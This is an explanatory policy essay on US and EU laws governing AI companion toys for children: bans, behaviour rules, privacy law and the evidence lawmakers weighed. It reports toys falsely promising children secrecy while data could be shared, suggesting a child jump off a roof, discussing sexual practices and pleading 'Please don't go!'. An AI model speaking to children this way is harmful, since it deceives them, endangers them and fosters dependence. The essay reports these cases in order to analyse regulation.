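A useful mark would show which requirements a toy had met, for what ages, on what date and with which software version. The European Union's new toy rules require each toy to have a digital product passport, which could carry this information. Buyers can open the passport, for example through a QR code, to see that the toy complies with the relevant rules (European Parliament's *Toy safety*). But if those rules don't mention secrecy, a toy that promises to keep secrets could still have a valid passport.

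Other guidance is broader. The third edition of UNICEF's guidance adds material on AI companions and includes a checklist. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* calls for regulation that prevents harm instead of reacting to it, which supports taking precautions where evidence is thin. BSI asks for "safety by design" and reports that half of UK children have already had an AI toy or learning device. The World Economic Forum (2022) recommended that smart toy companies follow a technical standard for age-appropriate digital services. Common Sense Media says a better toy would avoid fostering emotional dependence, add to human contact rather than replace it, and be open with children about what AI is. All of these recommendations are consistent with the table, but most would need to be turned into tests like the ones above.

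Toy makers agree with their critics most clearly about data. The Toy Association's *Statement on Internet Connected Toys* treats minimal data collection as central to privacy. In its *AI in Toys State and Federal Updates*, the group says it is drafting "rigorous, voluntary" AI guidelines with its members and outside lawyers. BBB National Programs, a US self-regulation body, spent 15 months developing a risk matrix for generative AI with companies from the toy, gaming, food and advertising technology industries. The matrix applies existing advertising and privacy guidelines, so it is most relevant to purchases and recording.

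Rules about friendship between children and toys are likely to be harder to agree on. Miko still markets Miko 3 as a "companion" that helps children express their feelings, and a voluntary code written by companies with such products may well not restrict that kind of marketing.

Shops can act faster than standards bodies. Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI toys marketed to children unless they meet its certification requirements, and Amazon says brands must meet extra safety and privacy requirements before it approves them. Rachel Franz of Fairplay said it was unclear how Amazon's approval would work and asked the company to make the process public. Fairplay also found that Amazon still sold AI companions marketed to adults. Many listings for toys for three-year-olds gave a much higher age, so the tests should apply to any toy that children are likely to use, whatever age the seller enters.

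## What the law requires and forbids

Lawmakers have tried two approaches to AI toys. One bans a class of toys for several years, however well a particular toy behaves. The other leaves products on sale but forbids certain behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings. California and New York have each taken both approaches.

### Two bans

California's SB 867 forbids anyone to make or sell a toy that includes a companion chatbot. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 10, 2026, and it applies from January 1, 2027 until January 1, 2031. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across interactions.

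The definition doesn't mention language models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), Hello Barbie could store details from a conversation and bring them up weeks later. So the ban could arguably cover a scripted doll, even if an adult had checked every line.

New York's S.9408A bans any children's toy with a built-in "AI companion", according to the amended bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The bill uses the federal definition of a toy, which covers products meant for play by children of 12 or younger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on November 24, 2026, and it takes effect on February 22, 2027, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). It lasts five years.

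The definition of an AI companion comes from an earlier New York law. Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* describes it as a system that simulates a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal issues. Because "and" joins these features, a toy that never asks an unprompted emotional question may not count as an AI companion.

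The two states also enforce their bans differently. In California, a person who has suffered an injury can sue for $1,000 per violation or the actual damages, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that the toy hurt anyone. New York's ban covers selling as well as manufacturing, but the amended enforcement clause refers only to "operators", who run or provide the AI companion in a toy. A shop that only stocks the toy might argue that it isn't an operator.

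The first version that the New York State Senate printed would also have required four state officials to study the toys and report within four years on their risks and benefits, including their educational value, whether children become dependent on them, how they respond to a child in danger, and whether parents use the controls. The study is missing from the amended Senate bill and from both amended Assembly versions in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026). A June press release from the Office of Senator Andrew Gounardes, *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), still described an interagency task force that would study the toys during the ban.

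### A bear, a speaker, a tablet and a robot

Neither ban is in force yet, so no court has interpreted the definitions. The table shows how they would probably apply.

| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Talking bear for ages 3 and up that remembers the child and asks how she feels | Banned | Banned |
| Ordinary family smart speaker | Legal; not a toy | Legal; not a toy |
| Tutoring tablet | Legal if it is for lessons; doubtful if a cartoon friend leads games on it | Same, but the cartoon friend must also meet the "AI companion" definition |
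| Home robot sold to households in general | Legal | Legal |
| Companion robot for ages 5 to 10 | Banned | Banned if it meets the "AI companion" definition |

The smart speaker is the easiest case. California also excludes voice-controlled speakers from its definition of a companion chatbot, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. A speaker with a language model and a long memory could lose that exclusion, though it would still be legal unless somebody designed or marketed it for play. An owl-shaped speaker for a child's bedroom would be harder to classify.

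Tutors are hard to classify because they often teach through play. ELLA, the storytelling robot that introduced itself as a "story buddy", would probably fall under California's ban if a company sold it as a toy. That ban would not cover an ordinary speaker running the *Three Bears in a Boat* program. Neither ban would cover the same chatbot in an app on an ordinary tablet, because the app isn't a physical toy.

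Both laws depend mainly on who a product is intended for, so they can fail to account for how children actually treat it. Misty, the robot that a ten-year-old called her best friend, would probably be legal if a company sold it as a general household robot. A robot designed for 14-year-olds to play with could be illegal in California but not in New York.

### What a device may say in New York

Hochul signed New York's rules on behaviour, S.9051, on October 28, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027 (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). The amended text, another New York State Senate *Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers generative systems that hold an ongoing conversation, including many tutors and speakers as well as toys. Because the rules apply to companies that provide the service, they also cover toys that families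 already own, which the sales ban doesn't.

The table applies the rules to things that a toy might say to a child.

| What the toy says | Does S.9051 forbid it? | Evidence behind a rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm a happy little bot" | Probably, as a claim to human emotions | Children aged 8 to 10 felt less close to a Nao robot after it said it lacked capacities such as emotions |
| "I'm your best friend" | Yes, as a claim to a personal relationship | Mostly precaution |
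| "Don't tell Mum what we talked about" | Yes, as encouragement of secrecy | Precaution; many adults kept a robot's secret, but nobody has tested a similar request on children |
| "Your secrets are safe with me" | Not clearly | Miko 3 told a tester this, though its maker's policy allowed data sharing |
| "Please don't go!" | Yes, as an emotional appeal | Toys have said it; little evidence on its effect |
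| "You could jump off the roof" | Not clearly, unless it counts as self-harm | Miko 3 suggested a roof to a tester who liked jumping |

The rule on emotions has the best support, but it goes further than the evidence requires by also forbidding outputs that suggest the system is a fictional character who is alive or has human emotions. A toy playing a dragon with a sore foot could break the rule, even if the child started the game. No experiment shows that this kind of play misleads children, so an exception for it would fit the research better.

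The rule on relationships covers professional and authority roles as well as friendship. The Cayla experiment gives some reason to include authority, since the adult got more children to open the forbidden box than the doll did. A toy that claims to be a teacher might be harder to refuse. But the rule can only control what the toy says. Children may still think of it as a friend, as they often did with robots that never claimed to be one.

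The law forbids a device to encourage a child to hide their interactions. It may not cover a device's false promise to keep a secret, which is less dangerous but better documented. The attorney general can prohibit further deceptive features by regulation, so New York could ban such promises without a new law.

S.9051 also stops a system from using personal information about a child more than 12 hours after obtaining it, or in a later session. This would keep a toy from asking on Tuesday about a nightmare the child described on Monday. But the rule doesn't require the company to delete the conversation, so it wouldn't have prevented Bondu from leaving 50,000 transcripts where strangers could read them.

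The law protects users whom a company actually knows to be under 18. But a company must also check that a user isn't a minor before offering the forbidden features, even if a parent registered the toy. Ticking a box that says "I am an adult" isn't enough. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

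### Objections from business

The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected to an earlier version of the law in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It warned that a tutor could break the rules by saying "I think you did a great job on that answer." Legislators then dropped two provisions the council opposed, a ban on chatbots saying "I" and a right for individuals to sue. The council also complained that the rules were too broad, and this still applies because the amended law has no exemption for education.

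The evidence on learning suggests that a tutor could do without such lines. The speaker that asked about the three bears gave plain feedback and still improved children's comprehension. The limit on memory could be a bigger problem for tutors. A good tutor needs to remember from one week to the next that a child confuses two words, and it isn't clear whether the child's mistakes are "matters personal to the user". New York could resolve this by stating that the phrase doesn't cover records of schoolwork.

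Rules about behaviour can also be too narrow. California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 1, 2026, with annual reports due from July 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI, then repeat the notice at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break. Many children will put a toy down long before the first repeat. The notice also doesn't have to say that the device lacks feelings, though saying so seemed to matter more in the experiments with Nao.

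SB 243 also requires a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its rule on sexual content covers only explicit images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, so the Kumma bear's detailed talk about sexual practices might not violate it.

Other states have chosen different intervals and restrictions. The Toy Association's *AI in Toys* (2026) describes bills that the Oregon and Washington legislatures passed in early 2026. Oregon's bill requires a break reminder every three hours and bans rewards for continued use. Washington's bill requires an AI notice every hour and restricts attempts to foster emotional attachment. Nobody has tested whether a four-year-old responds differently to a notice every hour than to one every three hours.

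### Federal privacy law and pending bills

The main US law on children's data is COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. It generally requires a company to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online, including voice recordings, from a child under 13. An exception covers recordings that a company uses only to answer the child's request and then deletes at once. The Federal Trade Commission tightened the rules in 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need separate consent to share children's data with third parties, unless the service depends on the sharing, and they may not keep the data indefinitely.

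These rules address several weaknesses in AI toys, but a parent's consent doesn't make stored data safe. Gounardes' office notes that in February 2026 two US senators found a public website with thousands of pieces of data about Miko's interactions with particular children. COPPA also doesn't regulate whether a toy claims to be lonely or suggests jumping off a roof.

Congress has considered broader rules. The GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, would require age checks and bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. The CHAT Act, from Senator Jon Husted, would let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's consent. Either bill could cover a toy, though both are mainly about chatbots on screens. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced.

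A federal law could also weaken the states' rules. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to protect minors who use AI and to avoid a fragmented set of state laws, while leaving states some room to address local concerns. Whether the toy bans would remain in force depends on the wording of such a law.

### Europe's slower timetable

The European Union's new Toy Safety Regulation has been in force since January 1, 2026, but most of its requirements apply only from August 1, 2030. Until then, the 2009 toy directive remains the main law on toy safety. The new regulation treats children's mental health and cognitive development as part of safety, so manufacturers will have to consider more than physical hazards such as overheating batteries. It does not specify how to test for risks to mental health or cognitive development. Just as a chemical standard sets a limit,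 a standard for these risks would need to define which of a toy's replies fail the test.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age in a way likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that encourages children to take on increasingly risky challenges. That example is closer to Alexa's penny challenge than anything in S.9051, although a single bad reply might not meet the legal test. Since August 2, 2026, the Act has also required companies to design AI systems so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

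The EU AI Act's strictest product requirements apply to an AI toy mainly when toy law requires an outside body to assess the toy. The requirements were originally due to take effect for such products on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2, 2028.

### What legislators had in front of them

Product tests were the main evidence about toys. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes the California arm of PIRG on its 2025 tests. The Assembly committee's analysis reproduces long exchanges between adult testers and the Kumma bear. In New York, Gounardes' office quoted a tester's chat with Miko about jumping and cited a survey in which nearly two-thirds of parents feared that AI toys would reduce children's time with family and friends. The survey did not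 measure whether the toys had that effect.

The other main evidence was the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots on screens. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet from the California bill's sponsor, begins with Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Assemblymember Alex Bores cited the death of another teenager, Adam Raine, in support of S.9051. These cases are directly relevant to chatbots for teenagers, but they are weak evidence about a toy bear that plays with a four-year-old, because the teenagers were older, had different kinds of conversations and used the chatbots privately for months.

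Studies of children played a small part in the case for the bill. In the Assembly analysis, Children Now, the bill's sponsor, claims that children trust and follow conversational AI even when it is wrong. It cites a 2017 exploratory study of children with voice assistants and similar devices, which used no generative toys. In later experiments, preschoolers often distrusted a robot that had made obvious mistakes, which doesn't fit such a broad claim. Children Now also says that children treat voice assistants as "virtual agents", citing an IBM page that defines the term.

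The analysis cites no study of children playing with a generative AI toy, and it doesn't mention the Cambridge report on Gabbo, which came out three months earlier. The legislators therefore had good evidence that some toys on sale were unfit for small children, but almost none about how such toys had affected children. A regulator doesn't need to wait until a child is injured to remove a toy that explains how to light a match. Banning every toy of the same kind is a larger step that depends more on precaution.

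### Would better toys come from a ban?

Supporters of the bans argue that companies released these products to children before anyone had set standards for them. Children Now says that a pause gives experts time to write those standards. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California adds that the bill does not affect ordinary interactive toys and educational technology. LegiScan's *CA SB867* records final votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate.

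The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) makes the most substantial case against the ban. The foundation, which favours free markets, argues that companies have no reason to compete on safety when even the safest toy is illegal. It also says that the ban could catch tutoring tools, that foreign companies will keep developing these toys, and that a freeze will limit what standards writers can learn from manufacturers. It was criticising an earlier version of the bill, which covered toys for anyone under 18. Legislators later lowered the age to 16 but didn't add an exemption for education.

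Kumma became much safer after bad publicity and after OpenAI suspended its maker, which suggests that pressure short of a ban can work. But Alilo's bunny failed PIRG's tests in both 2025 and 2026. The bans reduce the reward for making toys safer but don't remove it, because companies can still earn money from safer toys in other states and countries.

New York may have kept some of that reward by accident. A toy that complies with S.9051 can't ask unprompted emotional questions, and its use of personal memories is limited. If an AI companion must have all three features in Fenwick's summary, such a toy falls outside the sales ban. S.9408A could then work in practice as a ban on toys that break certain behaviour rules. A court might read the definition of an AI companion more broadly, so a company relying on this reading would be taking a risk.

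Other business groups worry about liability. The Civil Justice Association of California said that an unclear definition of "toy" would invite lawsuits. Legislators partly addressed this by limiting the definition to physical products. The California Retailers Association wanted the ban to apply only to shops that knowingly sold an illegal toy, but the final text doesn't include that condition. A small shop can't easily tell from the box whether a toy bear sustains relationships, so a public list of banned products would help.

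The Toy Association opposes moratoriums on AI toys and supports studying them instead, according to The Dispute Index. This position would be more persuasive if the open market had produced much research. Companies have sold millions of AI toys, but the two best studies of children using them involved 14 and eight children. A ban doesn't produce research either, and New York removed the study that was supposed to accompany its ban.

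The bans could also hinder the experiments that standards need, because neither exempts research. A California university that built a generative toy for a trial would be manufacturing one, and a New York team that lent toys to families might be distributing them. The practical risk in California is probably small, since someone would have to be injured and sue, but a university's lawyers may not want to rely on that. Researchers can still study toys that families already own, or work in other states. They would find it harder to compare two versions of the same toy, such as one that remembers the child and one that doesn't.

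Both states could amend their laws to allow supervised trials with ethical approval, parental consent and no sales. The ban would still protect children outside the trials. The case for such trials is stronger for tutors aimed at schoolchildren, who have more to gain, than for bedtime companions aimed at three-year-olds.
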